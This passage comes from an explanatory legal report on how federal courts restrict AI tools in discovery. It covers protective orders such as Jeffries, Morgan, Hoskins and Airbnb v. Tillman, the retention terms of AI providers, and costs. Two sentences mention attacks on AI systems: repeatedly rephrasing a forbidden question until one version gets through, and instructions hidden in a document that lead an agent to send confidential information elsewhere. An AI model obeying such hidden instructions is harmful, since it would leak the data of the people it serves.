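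Some of the differences would matter in discovery. Amazon, Google and OpenAI indicated that they might train on uploaded files, whereas Microsoft excluded file contents from training. Microsoft could therefore have trained on the text of an inspection report pasted into Copilot, but not on the same report attached as a file. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, or for three years if human reviewers had seen them. It also told users not to enter confidential information.

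King and colleagues found that companies typically did not train on business customers' data. They call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get privacy by default and consumers must request it or cannot get it. The study covers what companies disclosed, not what they did with the data, and several of the policies have probably changed since. It is good evidence that a lawyer should not trust a consumer chatbot's default settings, but it can't establish whether a particular product complies today.

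### Business accounts

A standard seat on ChatGPT Business, which gives one person access, costs $25 a month, or $20 a month with annual billing, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*. OpenAI does not train on the workspace's data. It previously required at least two paid seats, but by December 2026 a customer could start with one. Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* lists the same prices for Claude, with a minimum of two members.

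Even on its Business and Enterprise plans, OpenAI saves chats until the user deletes them. Enterprise administrators can set an automatic time limit, but it must be at least 90 days. Saving chats this way is compatible with the *Jeffries* order as long as someone makes sure that every user deletes the material when the case ends.

Customers have less control over flagged chats. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* allows the company to keep a business customer's chat for up to two years if an automated system flags it as breaking the usage policy, and the system's scores for up to seven years. This may matter more in a chemical case than in most others. A lawyer for the plaintiffs has good reason to ask how much ethylene oxide was in a tank, how it could have escaped and what it would do to the neighbours. A safety filter might flag those questions, though there is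 no public evidence that this has happened in litigation.

An account like this probably meets the *Jeffries* conditions if the party gives notice, restricts access and deletes everything at the end. The remaining risk is a court order like the one in the New York Times case, which covered ChatGPT Team (now called Business).

### Developer interfaces and zero data retention

A firm can also send documents to a model through an API, using its own software or a vendor's. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only when the customer has opted in. It normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for misuse. Customers need its approval for zero data retention, under which it stores neither prompts nor answers.

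OpenAI's zero data retention does not cover file storage, searchable document indexes, batch processing or fine-tuning, so content in them can remain on the company's servers. A law firm would probably want these features for a large production. A firm with a zero-retention agreement could upload 50,000 documents to a search index and leave them there indefinitely. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice.

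The *Jeffries* order does not seem to require zero retention, since logs that expire after 30 days will normally be gone years before the case ends. Zero retention is more useful for clawback. If Harcros recalls a privileged email the day after a firm uploads it, a firm on standard terms may have to wait weeks for the log to expire, while a firm with zero retention may have nothing to recover from the provider.

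How long Anthropic keeps a customer's data can depend on the model. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days for a short list of its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Eligible business customers can get a temporary exemption while Anthropic introduces a system that lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. The customer's existing terms still apply to other Claude models.

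Anthropic says it retains conversations because some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden question until one works. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, no employee can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after a safety system flags something, and the company logs each access. OpenAI has instead chosen an automated system that, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), looks for patterns across requests and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the underlying text.

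These differences also apply when the models run on other companies' clouds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, blocks a request from an account with zero retention if the chosen model requires data to be kept. A notice under the *Jeffries* order that names only "Claude" or "ChatGPT" would therefore not tell the other side enough to judge the tool. The notice should also give the plan, the model and the retention settings, and a lawyer who later switches models should probably send another notice.

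### Legal review platforms

A legal review platform stores the documents in a case and lets lawyers search and label them. It is often the most practical choice because its main purpose is managing access to those documents. But many vendors send text to another company's language model, so two sets of terms can apply. For example, the vendor may promise to delete everything at the end of the case while the model's provider keeps 30 days of logs.

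Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude offer its temporary zero-retention option to their own business customers, but a lawyer cannot assume that a particular vendor has arranged this. The vendor's contract should identify the model provider, limit what the provider may keep, and prohibit both companies from training shared models on the documents. Vendors usually price these platforms case by case, often by the amount of data or number of users, so a small firm has to ask for a quote before comparing them with a chatbot subscription.

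### Open-weight models on a party's own machines

The most closed option is often to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the law firm's own computer. The developer receives no prompts, so the firm doesn't have to rely on anyone else's deletion schedule.

A firm using an open-weight model has to rely on its own safeguards, which should cover the office backup as well as saved conversations and search indexes. A lawyer's computer with weak passwords is not a secure environment. The firm must also run the model itself. Several websites offer the same open-weight models as online services, and a document submitted to one is subject to that website's terms.

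### The plaintiffs' cost objection

The plaintiffs told the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas that the companies' proposal would raise their costs by denying them open tools for "otherwise unprotected discovery materials". Mitchell rejected this argument because they offered no support for the claimed burden and did not try to quantify it. She added that they and their lawyers had started a class action knowing that such cases involve many expenses, including expert witnesses and electronic discovery. She also agreed with the companies that the proposal applied equally to everyone, and concluded that it put "the same financial burden" on both sides.

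The last of these points is the weakest, because the same rule can burden one side more than the other. The companies have six decades of records about the plant, and the plaintiffs have to read what the companies produce, so a limit on processing an opponent's documents mainly affects the plaintiffs. Large companies and their law firms are also likely to use secure systems already. Mitchell could have said that the extra burden was small without claiming that it was equal for both sides.

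The amendment probably added little cost, because the first protective order already confined stamped documents to closed tools. Any plaintiffs' lawyer who wanted AI help with those documents already had to get a closed tool, so the amendment added only the cost of using it for unstamped documents too.

### A rough estimate for a small firm

Suppose a small firm uses AI for one year in a case with 50,000 documents. The estimate uses the following assumptions:

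- Three people each have a standard ChatGPT Business seat, billed monthly, for everyday questions.
- The documents average 1,500 words and already contain readable text.
- The firm puts each document through Claude Sonnet 5.5 once, on standard API terms, to label it and write a short summary.
- Each request includes 500 tokens of instructions, and each answer is 200 tokens long.
- A contractor charges $100 an hour for 20 hours of setup.
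- A lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour spends 20 hours on notices, objections and deletion.

The seat price is OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with a token equal to roughly 0.75 English words. The other figures are made up for illustration.

At that rate, a 1,500-word document is about 2,000 tokens. With the instructions, each request has 2,500 tokens of input, so 50,000 requests come to 125 million. The answers add 10 million tokens of output.

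| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot seats | 3 people × 12 months × $25 | $900 |
| Input to the model | 125 million tokens at $2 per million | $250 |
| Output from the model | 10 million tokens at $10 per million | $100 |
| Setup | 20 hours × $100 | $2,000 |
| Notices, objections and deletion | 20 hours × $300 | $6,000 |
| Total | | $9,250 |

The model itself costs $350 for 50,000 documents, or 0.7 cents each. A million documents of the same length would cost $7,000. If the model reasoned at length and produced five times as much output, the cost for 50,000 documents would rise to $750. Anthropic's half-price batch service would reduce these costs. Scanned records from the 1970s could cost considerably more, because the firm would first have to turn the images into text, and someone would have to check old or faint pages.

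Most of the total is for people's time, and most of that time would be needed under the first order too. If 80% of the documents were unstamped, processing them would account for $280 of the $350. The amendment would therefore add about $280 in direct software costs, plus any extra time spent managing the additional documents. The estimate leaves out the time a lawyer would spend checking the AI's work, because an open tool's work would need the same checking.

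A free chatbot would not be a realistic substitute for this kind of review. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a limit of about 12 pages of text per message for the free plan's standard model. At 500 words a page, the production would be 150,000 pages and need at least 12,500 messages. Even at one minute each, pasting them would take more than 200 hours, and the plan's other usage limits would slow the work further. The plaintiffs' objection makes more sense for occasional questions about a few documents, where a free tool does save money.

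Running a model locally is harder to justify on cost alone. Assuming a suitable computer costs $5,000, the firm would need to do about 14 reviews of this size to save that much in API fees. A firm might still buy one to avoid arguments about an outside provider's terms.

On these figures, quantifying the burden would probably not have helped the *Jeffries* plaintiffs, because a few thousand dollars is a modest expense in a proposed class action of this size.

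### Self-represented litigants

The same expense can be a greater burden for someone without a lawyer. Archie Morgan, who was representing himself in a discrimination suit against a former employer, complained that AI restrictions would create an unfair technological gap because the employer's law firm had its own AI systems. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026), Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado restricted the use of AI on Confidential Information but took his complaint seriously.

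She acknowledged that her order would, for now at least, rule out "most, if not all, mainstream low-to-no-cost AI" for that material, and that this disadvantages self-represented litigants. She thought suitable accounts might be available only through an organisation's purchasing department, or at a price these litigants were unlikely to pay. In a footnote, she asked how people without expensive legal services would keep up as large firms spend thousands of dollars on better and more secure AI. Mitchell did not have to address that question because the *Jeffries* plaintiffs have lawyers.

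Price is less of an obstacle than it was when Dominguez Braswell wrote this in March 2026. One person can now buy a single ChatGPT Business seat online for $25 a month, or $300 a year. That may be a lot for someone who has just lost a job, but it is far less than a lawyer costs. The contract for that seat may or may not satisfy her order.

The work of complying is probably a bigger obstacle. A self-represented litigant has to understand how consumer and business accounts differ, find the relevant promises in the contract, keep a record of them and delete the right files at the end. A law firm can spread that work across many cases. It can also more easily negotiate terms that OpenAI's self-service plan does not include, such as zero data retention.

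Dominguez Braswell strongly cautioned both parties in *Morgan* against marking too many documents confidential, because marking a document would rule out using cheap AI tools on it. Under the *Jeffries* rule, marking fewer documents would not help, because the rule also covers unmarked ones. A self-represented litigant could not use a free chatbot even on a company's unmarked staff handbook.

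## How other federal courts restrict AI tools in discovery

Most federal judges known to have put AI terms in protective orders applied them only to confidential material. The *Jeffries* order and at least one order in a criminal case in Illinois also restrict AI use with non-confidential material. The orders also differ in which tools they allow, who must approve or document the choice of tool, and whether the parties agreed to the AI terms.

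| Order | Material covered | Tools allowed | Approval or paperwork | Agreed or imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jeffries* (Kansas, March 2026) | All discovery materials | Closed tools | Notice to the other parties, who may object | Imposed over the plaintiffs' objection |
| *Fiorito* (Minnesota, July 2025) | Confidential data | No generative AI | None | Unclear |
| *Jackson* and *Navarro Hernandez* (Washington State, June and November 2025) | Protected material | Tools in which no outsider keeps rights to the data without agreeing to the order | The outsider's agreement, if it keeps such rights | Unclear |
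| *Warner* (Michigan, October 2025) | Documents marked confidential | None | None | The court changed its earlier order |
| *Morgan* (Colorado, March 2026) | Confidential Information | Tools whose providers make certain promises by contract | The user keeps written proof of the promises | The judge wrote it after rejecting both sides' drafts |
| *Litton* (California, May 2026) | Protected material | No limit specific to AI | Records of compliance | The judge refused the defendants' AI terms |
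| *Hoskins* (Illinois, May 2026) | All materials received under the order | Tools that do not train on the material or expose it to outsiders | Written notice, certification and the government's acknowledgement | Agreed |

### Flat bans

The simplest rule is to keep confidential documents out of AI tools altogether. Bush quotes a clause from *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council* (Minnesota, 1 July 2025) that forbids the parties to give confidential data to any generative AI platform, such as ChatGPT. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Michigan, 30 October 2025), the court changed its earlier protective order to include an even shorter clause, quoted by Berman (2025) in *Order Prohibiting Upload of Confidential Discovery Documents to Artificial Intelligence (“AI”)*: "any documents marked confidential shall not be uploaded onto any AI platform".

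*Fiorito* covers only generative tools, so lawyers can still use older software that ranks documents by relevance. *Warner*, read literally, bars that software too. Neither clause makes an exception for closed tools. If *Jeffries* had a clause like either one, a lawyer might not be able to run a stamped Harcros report through a model on the law firm's own server, even though the report would never leave the firm.

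Bush thinks a flat ban makes sense when there are few confidential documents or the parties are unsophisticated. Nobody has to interpret a provider's contract, and he considers the ban almost impossible to break unknowingly. But accidental violations are becoming easier, because word processors and PDF readers now come with generative assistants that can read any open document.

These restrictions can be a heavy burden on people without lawyers. The plaintiffs in *Fiorito*, *Warner* and *Morgan* all represented themselves. A law firm can assign staff to read documents that it may not give to an AI tool, but someone working alone has to read them all.

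Some judges impose bans through standing orders, which apply to everyone who appears before them. One such order, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, forbids lawyers and self-represented litigants to put "any information subject to a protective order" into any AI tool. That wording would work badly with the *Jeffries* approach, because if a party before that judge obtained a protective order covering all discovery materials, the ban would arguably keep even unmarked documents out of closed tools.

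### The data-rights test

Two criminal cases in Washington State, *US v. Jackson* (decided on 12 June 2025) and *US v. Navarro Hernandez* (decided on 26 November 2025), restrict AI tools based on who has rights to the data. In both cases, nobody may load protected material into an AI tool, "generative or not", if someone who has not explicitly agreed to the protective order keeps rights to the data.

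Bush takes this to mean that the AI provider must agree to the order, which he thinks most commercial providers will refuse. The wording seems a little more generous, because a provider that keeps no rights would not have to agree to anything. A defence lawyer could therefore use a model on the office computer, and perhaps a commercial service with zero data retention. The clause is less clear about a provider that promises not to train on a document but stores it for 30 days to look for misuse. A cautious lawyer would assume that this provider has kept some rights, since the clause does not define "rights".

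The test should remain useful as tools change because it does not depend on how a tool works or what it is called. Bush recommends it for criminal cases, where few people handle the evidence, which may include informants' recordings or grand jury material. However, users have to work out a provider's rights from its terms of service, which can be ambiguous and which the provider may be able to change without users' consent. Keeping track of these terms would be much harder in a case like *Jeffries*, where each side has several law firms, along with experts and vendors.

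### The contract terms required in *Morgan*

The clause in *Archie Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, is more detailed, and Dominguez Braswell explained how she arrived at it. The dispute began when V2X did not produce an insurance policy. Morgan said the company was withholding it until he named his AI tool and accepted limits on using it. V2X eventually produced the policy but also asked the judge to impose limits and make him name the tool. Both sides wanted an AI clause and submitted competing drafts.

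V2X's draft barred anyone from training an AI tool on confidential information without the producing party's written permission. It also required that permission to send the information to software, unless the user could delete the information and had checked the security and contract of any other provider the software would pass it to. Morgan's draft required a "secure, closed-circuit environment" and prohibited uploads to any service whose terms let the provider train on the data or have its staff review it.

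Dominguez Braswell found that Morgan's draft offered too little protection. In her view, a secure environment keeps intruders out but does not address the distinct risks of widely available AI platforms. She called his restrictions on training "very limited and vague".

Her clause suggests what Morgan's draft lacked. She requires a contract that prohibits training, whereas his draft asked only whether the provider's terms permitted it. Terms that never mention training would therefore satisfy his draft but not her clause. King and colleagues found that Amazon's written policies in 2025, for example, did not address training on chats. Morgan's draft also gave the user no right to have data deleted. However, it was stricter about review by the provider's staff, which her clause does not expressly mention.

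She preferred V2X's draft but called it "over-engineered". The draft seemed vague to Morgan because it appeared to match the details of V2X's contracts with AI providers. It also named products, including Bard, which Google had already renamed Gemini.

The clause she wrote bars the parties from submitting Confidential Information to any "modern artificial intelligence platform" unless the provider's contract does three things:

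1. It prohibits the provider from storing or using what users submit to train or improve its model.
2. It prohibits the provider from passing submissions to anyone else, except where the service depends on it. Any such recipient must accept obligations at least as protective as the order's.
3. It lets the user remove or delete all Confidential Information on request.

Anyone who thinks a tool qualifies must keep written documentation of these promises.

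Bush considers the *Morgan* approach the best starting point for complex civil cases, because many business contracts already contain the promises it requires and a lawyer can check them. It is also stricter than *Jeffries* on deletion. According to Mitchell's summary, *Jeffries* requires deletion at the end of the case, while *Morgan* requires a right to delete at any time, which is more useful for clawback. A provider that keeps misuse logs for 30 days even when the customer asks for deletion might not qualify.

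The clause fits self-hosted models badly because a firm that runs its own model normally has no contract with a provider about the documents. Read literally, the clause would bar what is probably the most secure option. A judge would be unlikely to punish a firm for using a self-hosted model, but a careful lawyer would get the other side's agreement first.

The judge also ordered Morgan to name, within ten days, any AI platform he had used on material that V2X had marked confidential. He had argued that his choice of software was work product, meaning material prepared for the litigation that an opponent normally cannot demand. She agreed that a self-represented litigant's work with AI can have that protection, but found that he had not explained how a product's name would reveal his strategy. He also appeared to have already submitted Confidential Information to an AI platform, so V2X was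 entitled to know which one. V2X then had ten days to tell the court whether it wanted anything further.

Courts differ on whether people lose these protections by using AI. In *US v. Heppner*, a New York judge denied work-product protection to a criminal defendant who had used AI without his lawyer's involvement, but the courts in *Warner* and *Morgan* protected self-represented civil litigants.

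### Further orders in April and May 2026

Berman, writing for EDRM, which publishes on electronic discovery, lists several more cases as signs that AI clauses are becoming routine, including *Stansfield v. IBM* in Nevada (16 April 2026), and *In re ByHeart* (23 April) and *Rudasill v. Swiss Re* (13 May) in New York. He suggests that such clauses are becoming a "standard of care", so that a lawyer who failed to ask for one might be considered careless, though he accepts that this is debatable. His list shows that judges in several districts are willing to adopt AI terms, but not how common those terms are, because he selected the cases for their AI terms and federal courts receive hundreds of thousands of civil suits every year.

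*ByHeart*, a group of lawsuits about infant formula, has the most technically precise of these clauses. As Favro describes it, the clause bars anyone from uploading protected material to an AI application unless the application meets certain conditions. Among other things, the application must not train its models on the material or absorb it into "model weights", and it must have "administrative controls" for deleting the material and blocking access to it.

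Naming the weights is useful because they are the only place from which a provider cannot reliably remove a document. A provider that stores a file and deletes it on demand could satisfy the clause.

A Connecticut order comes from a lawsuit much closer in subject to *Jeffries*, since both involve toxic-exposure claims against chemical companies. Firefighters and their unions are among those suing the makers of PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, over exposure from protective gear. Mealey's *PFAS Protective Order Sets Protocol For Confidentiality, Use Of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge approved terms that keep confidential material used in generative AI tools off public cloud servers and out of the training of public models. The reported AI terms cover only confidential material.

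The condition on servers could be stricter than anything in *Jeffries*. Engineers normally use "public cloud" to mean computing services that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent to many customers. Many legal review platforms run on those services. If the Connecticut order uses the term this way, it could rule out a platform that would count as closed in Kansas.

### *Litton v. Roblox*

In *Litton v. Roblox*, decided on 27 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang of the federal court in northern California refused to add AI terms to the protective order. The plaintiffs in the 28 related cases allege that video games from Roblox, Microsoft, Mojang and Epic Games harmed them. The defendants wanted to change section 7.1 of the court's model protective order to cover the use of confidential and highly confidential information in AI tools.

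Kang treated the court's model order as presumptively reasonable, so the defendants had to justify departing from it. He decided they had not, because his own standing order already covered AI tools, and he applied that standing order to the cases. He let the defendants ask again in the second phase of discovery if they could show good cause.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Peter H. Kang* (2023) mostly covers court filings. Lawyers must identify text that an AI tool drafted, check its citations and disclose AI-generated evidence. One paragraph on confidentiality warns that the owner of a publicly available AI tool may be able to see or keep what users submit. Anyone who uses AI while preparing documents for submission in a case must therefore comply with any protective order and keep records to prove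 it, such as a copy of every prompt.

The standing order does not ban any tool, require any contract terms or set different rules for open and closed tools. It does tell the parties to discuss AI issues early and report them to the judge. This gives them a chance to propose terms, but Kang rejected the ones the defendants proposed in *Litton*.

eDiscovery Today's *Changes from the Model Protective Order to Address AI Rejected by Court* finds the decision circular, because the standing order tells people to follow the protective order that the defendants were trying to strengthen. Berman adds that the standing order focuses on filings, while the defendants seemed concerned about using discovery materials outside court. Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to search an opponent's documents months before writing any motion. It is doubtful whether Kang's paragraph on confidentiality would apply.

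Both criticisms are fair, but the model order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California already imposes substantial restrictions. Recipients may use protected material "only for prosecuting, defending, or attempting to settle this litigation". They must store it so that only authorised people have access. They may show confidential items only to listed groups, which include professional vendors who have signed an agreement to follow the order.

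Uploading a stamped document to an open tool would probably violate the model order even without an AI clause, because the provider of a free chatbot has signed nothing and training a commercial product is unrelated to the lawsuit. Dominguez Braswell similarly thought the original order in *Morgan* "arguably" covered AI already. The California form could be stricter than *Jeffries* on closed tools, because the provider might count as a vendor that has to sign, and there is no such requirement in Mitchell's summary.

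Kang's approach leaves lawyers uncertain, because they have to infer from general words about access and storage whether a particular AI product is acceptable. Bush notes that in most places nobody has tested the argument that an ordinary protective order already covers uploads to AI. Saved prompts don't prevent a breach, though they can help prove one afterwards. However, Kang avoided writing detailed technical rules before anyone had shown that the cases needed them, and he can still add some later.

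The reported request in *Litton* concerned confidential and highly confidential information, so Kang did not have to decide whether a court may restrict AI use on unmarked documents. The decision therefore does not reject the *Jeffries* rule. Berman could not tell whether the defendants wanted to limit the plaintiffs' uploads of their documents, or whether they also had closed tools in mind. The decision shows that adding AI terms may be hard where the court already has a model order, even for material everyone agrees is sensitive.

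### Documents that nobody marked confidential

On 12 May 2026, Bush found that *Jeffries* was the only one of his four models to cover more than confidential material. On 28 May, a federal court in northern Illinois amended the protective order in a criminal case, *US v. Hoskins*. The new AI paragraph covers "any Materials received pursuant to this order", apparently whether or not they are marked confidential.

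Defence lawyers in *Hoskins* must give the government written notice and wait for an acknowledgement before using an AI tool on any of these materials. The notice must identify the tool and certify that it will not use the materials for training or expose them to unauthorised people. The lawyers must also certify that they have taken reasonable steps to keep the materials confidential and will delete everything at the end of the case. The order prohibits them from submitting materials to a public AI system that trains on what users send, because of "the practical inability to claw back or delete data" once a model has been trained on it.

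That is also Mitchell's main technical argument, but *Hoskins* provides limited support for her ruling. The defence agreed to the government's request, so the judge did not have to resolve a dispute. The *Hoskins* order also appears to limit who may access any of the materials. In *Jeffries*, by contrast, the parties may publish an unmarked document but may not put it into an open tool. *Hoskins* does not seem to create that mismatch, so it offers little guidance on whether one is justified in a civil case.

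The best argument for Mitchell's broader rule is still that clauses like those in *Fiorito*, *Warner* and *Morgan* would not keep a privileged email out of an open tool if a company produced it by mistake and without a stamp.

The narrower clauses tie the restriction to a decision about a particular document, and the other side can challenge that decision. They also leave people free to use cheap tools on ordinary documents, as Dominguez Braswell intended when she said that nothing in her order restricted AI uses that did not involve Confidential Information. That seems a reasonable balance for most lawsuits, especially if the judge also orders that accidental disclosure does not waive privilege.

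### Who checks the choice of tool

The *Morgan* clause leaves each side to judge its own tools and keep the evidence for its judgment. This is quick and reveals nothing to the opponent unless a dispute arises, but someone who misreads a contract may not find out until after the upload. The parties in *Airbnb v. Tillman* went further and chose written certification.

*Jeffries* lets the other side object first, though that side could object just to cause delay. *Hoskins* gives the other side even more influence, because the defence cannot start until the government acknowledges its notice. The *Hoskins* clause does not expressly let prosecutors refuse, but it sets no deadline for their reply, so a court copying it should add one.

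Bush suggests applying the *Morgan* conditions to confidential material in general and requiring advance notice only for especially sensitive categories, such as trade secrets or medical records. This would keep most of the benefit of the *Jeffries* procedure with far fewer disputes. The parties would have to agree on the categories, but they already make similar decisions when they negotiate an ordinary protective order.

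### Why none of these orders binds another court

A trial court's decision does not bind other trial courts, or even the same judge in a later case. Dominguez Braswell called *Heppner*, a ruling from New York, "of course not binding on this Court". Federal trial judges must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for their region. Kansas and Colorado are both in the Tenth Circuit, so a decision from that appeals court could settle the question in both states.

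Such a decision may take a long time. Parties normally cannot appeal a discovery order until the case is over, and by then few will care which AI tools they were allowed to use. Appeals courts also give trial judges wide discretion over protective orders. The Tenth Circuit could easily conclude that Mitchell and Dominguez Braswell both made reasonable choices for their cases.

There is little sign so far that *Jeffries* has changed what other judges do. *Morgan* came five days later and does not cite it. The AI paragraph in *Hoskins* uses similar reasoning but does not mention *Jeffries*. In Kansas, the clause in *Airbnb* was a modified version of the court's form, which covers only Confidential Information.

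Lawyers have shown more interest. Bush recommends using *Jeffries* to protect a client's documents in cases involving critical infrastructure, the GDPR or unusually sensitive data. He warns that a party who demands the same restriction in a routine contract dispute risks looking obstructive.

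## When an AI agent reads files on a party's own computer

Most AI clauses in protective orders are written for cases where someone pastes or uploads a document into an AI tool. An AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps, can open files itself, so the user doesn't need to do either. On 2 December 2026, in *Airbnb v. Tillman*, Magistrate Judge Jennifer B. Wieland of the Kansas federal court held that a defendant who had given an agent access to a folder of confidential documents had "submitted" them to it, even though the files stayed on his hard drive.

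### The files on Tillman's hard drive

In Airbnb's trademark suit against Alan Tillman, who has no lawyer, the parties took the optional AI paragraph from the Kansas form and added a certification step. Under the version the court entered on 6 March 2026, a party that "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool must "first certify in writing" to the other side that the form's three safeguards on deletion, access and security are in place.

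Airbnb then produced marketing data, campaign reports, settlement agreements, enforcement correspondence and an expert's report. On 22 April, it emailed Tillman to remind him of the procedures he had to follow before "uploading" any of its documents to an AI tool, and he promised to comply. Robinson observes that Tillman later based his defence on the word "uploading".

At his deposition on 29 July, Tillman testified that ChatGPT had helped him write nearly all of his papers for the lawsuit. He insisted that the protective order covered only uploading and that he had uploaded nothing, but he admitted that AI had examined the expert's report. Two weeks later, he wrote in an email that he kept all the case files, including all those Airbnb had marked confidential, in a folder on his D: drive. He had given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, permission to open that folder when it worked on the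 lawsuit. Codex ran through his ChatGPT account, which he said had been at least a Business account throughout the federal case.

An opponent may never learn of such a set-up unless the user describes it. In *Warner*, the court refused to let the defendants investigate a self-represented plaintiff's use of AI, calling the request a "fishing expedition". According to Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*, the court also noted that the defendants had no evidence of confidential documents going to an AI platform. Airbnb, by contrast, had Tillman's own testimony about the set-up.

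### How an agent reads a local file

Tillman was right that the files stayed on his drive, but the text in them probably did not. An agent usually consists of a program on the user's computer and a language model on the provider's servers. Suppose Tillman asks it to find the weak points in the expert's report:

1. The program sends his request to the model, along with a list of actions it can carry out, such as searching a folder or opening a file.
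2. The model replies with an instruction to open the report.
3. The program opens the report on his drive and sends some or all of its text to the model.
4. The model replies with another instruction or with an answer, and the program repeats the cycle until it has the answer.

The report stays in its folder, but after step 3 the provider has the report's text and can log it like text that a user pastes into a chat window. How the text reached the provider makes little difference for retention and training.

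An agent does not necessarily send everything in the folder. A keyword search might send only file names and matching lines, and a script that counts pages might send only the total. Someone who gives an agent a folder of 5,000 documents and asks about one of them may reveal far less than someone who uploads the whole folder to a chatbot. But the user may have to check a record of the agent's actions to know which files it opened.

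If the model runs on the user's own computer, step 3 happens on that machine and no provider receives the text. Some agent programs can work this way with an open-weight model. The user still has to check what else the agent can do, because one that can search the web might put a sentence from a confidential report into its query. Instructions hidden in a document can also cause an agent to send information elsewhere. Tillman was evidently using a model on a provider's servers, since he told Airbnb about retention and backup systems that the provider controlled.

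### Why access counted as submission

At a discovery conference on 8 September, Wieland said she could not believe, "under any read of the English language", that giving Codex access to all of Airbnb's confidential documents was not submitting them. In December, she found that Tillman had violated the order by giving Codex that access without first certifying the safeguards.

Tillman had asked Wieland to rewrite the clause so that submission meant an AI program's "intentional selection, retrieval, indexing, or review" of a document, even if the file stayed on the user's computer. This would presumably have distinguished the documents Codex worked on from others in the same folder. Wieland thought the change was unnecessary. She added that Tillman's definition would still cover what he did, because his program had intentionally reviewed Airbnb's documents.

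Her ruling is easy to accept for the expert's report, but less so for files that Codex could have opened and perhaps never did. In ordinary English, someone who leaves a filing cabinet unlocked for an assistant has not submitted every paper in it. If access counts as submission, people who never asked an AI to do anything could also violate the order because an assistant built into their software can read stored files.

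The best argument for Wieland's reading is that the clause requires certification *before* submission. A person who uploads documents one by one can certify before each upload, but a person who gives an agent access to a folder lets the model choose which files to open. If submission happened only when the agent opened a file, the user might not find out until afterwards. The user can therefore be sure of certifying in time only by doing so before granting access.

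The form order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas has a sentence requiring courts to read the order "strictly" in favour of "public disclosure and open proceedings". If the *Airbnb* order kept that sentence, Tillman could have cited it to ask for a narrow meaning of "submit". It would have given him only some support, because it protects the public's access to lawsuits, which his private use of Codex did not advance.

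His defence would have been much stronger under the *Warner* clause, which mentions only documents "uploaded" to an AI platform. The *Fiorito* clause that Bush quotes also applies to anyone who would "otherwise disclose" confidential data to an AI platform, which plainly covers text an agent sends to a provider but perhaps not unused access to a folder. In *Morgan*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado told the self-represented plaintiff not to upload, input or submit confidential material, and that wording leaves the same doubt about unused access. Lawyers drafting a clause could avoid the argument by adding the words "or give an AI tool access to".

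### What the judge granted and refused

Under Rule 37(b), the sanctions for disobeying a discovery order range from paying the other side's expenses to losing the case. Wieland granted both sides' motions in part, with these results:

- Tillman may not use any AI-enabled program to access or review material that Airbnb marked confidential. This bar is permanent.
- He must move those files out of his AI tools' reach, by deadlines that run from 9 to 31 December.
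- He must pay Airbnb's reasonable expenses for briefing the sanctions motion.
- He may still use AI for the rest of his case, because Wieland refused a casewide ban.
- His AI-assisted filings stay in the record, because she declined to strike them.

The permanent bar is the harshest of these for someone without a lawyer, who now has to read all of Airbnb's confidential documents unaided. It also goes further than the clause he broke, which allowed any tool once he had certified the safeguards. The bar seems to rule out even a model running offline on his own computer. Read literally, it might also stop him from opening a document in a PDF reader with a built-in assistant.

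Wieland could have let him use AI again after a proper certification. But she had little reason to rely on another promise from him, because he had promised in April to follow the clause and later said he could not vouch for part of what it required.

Her refusal of a casewide ban fits the clause, which protects only confidential material. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (“AI”) in Preparing Court Filings*, a standing order, also acknowledges that AI can help courts resolve cases in a "just, speedy, and inexpensive" way. It addresses false statements and invented citations, not where a party's files go. Tillman had used ChatGPT on nearly all of his filings, so striking them could have left him with almost no defence on the record. That would have been a severe penalty, given that no one outside the case is reported to have seen Airbnb's documents.

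Either side can object to the district judge within 14 days of service, so until about 16 December, or a few days later if the court served Tillman by mail. No objection was known as of 5 December. An objection does not normally suspend a magistrate judge's order, so Tillman would probably have to meet the 9 December deadline even if he planned to object.

### What a deletion promise can cover

Moving the files stops Codex from reading them again, but it does not remove text that the provider has already received. The clause required Tillman to certify that he "can delete all Confidential Information from the AI tool". He told Airbnb that at the end of the case he could erase his folder and the outputs saved on his machine, but that he had no way to "independently certify" what happened in the provider's own storage and backups.

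Almost any customer of an online AI service would have to give the same candid answer he did. Users control their own files and any sessions or summaries the agent saves on their computer. They can also delete conversations from their accounts, and under a business contract the provider may promise to delete its copies within 30 days. But users cannot inspect the provider's backups, find copies it set aside for a misuse investigation, or override a court order requiring it to preserve its logs.

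Zero data retention reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the exceptions vary by provider. A party can honestly certify that its provider has agreed by contract not to store anything, but not that the provider's systems never do.

Read literally, "can delete all" would rule out nearly every online tool. The Kansas form almost certainly wasn't meant to do that, since it includes a paragraph on how to use AI tools. A sensible judge would probably let a party rely on the provider's contract to certify deletion. The *Morgan* clause avoids the problem because it requires users to document what the provider has promised, not to vouch for how its systems work.

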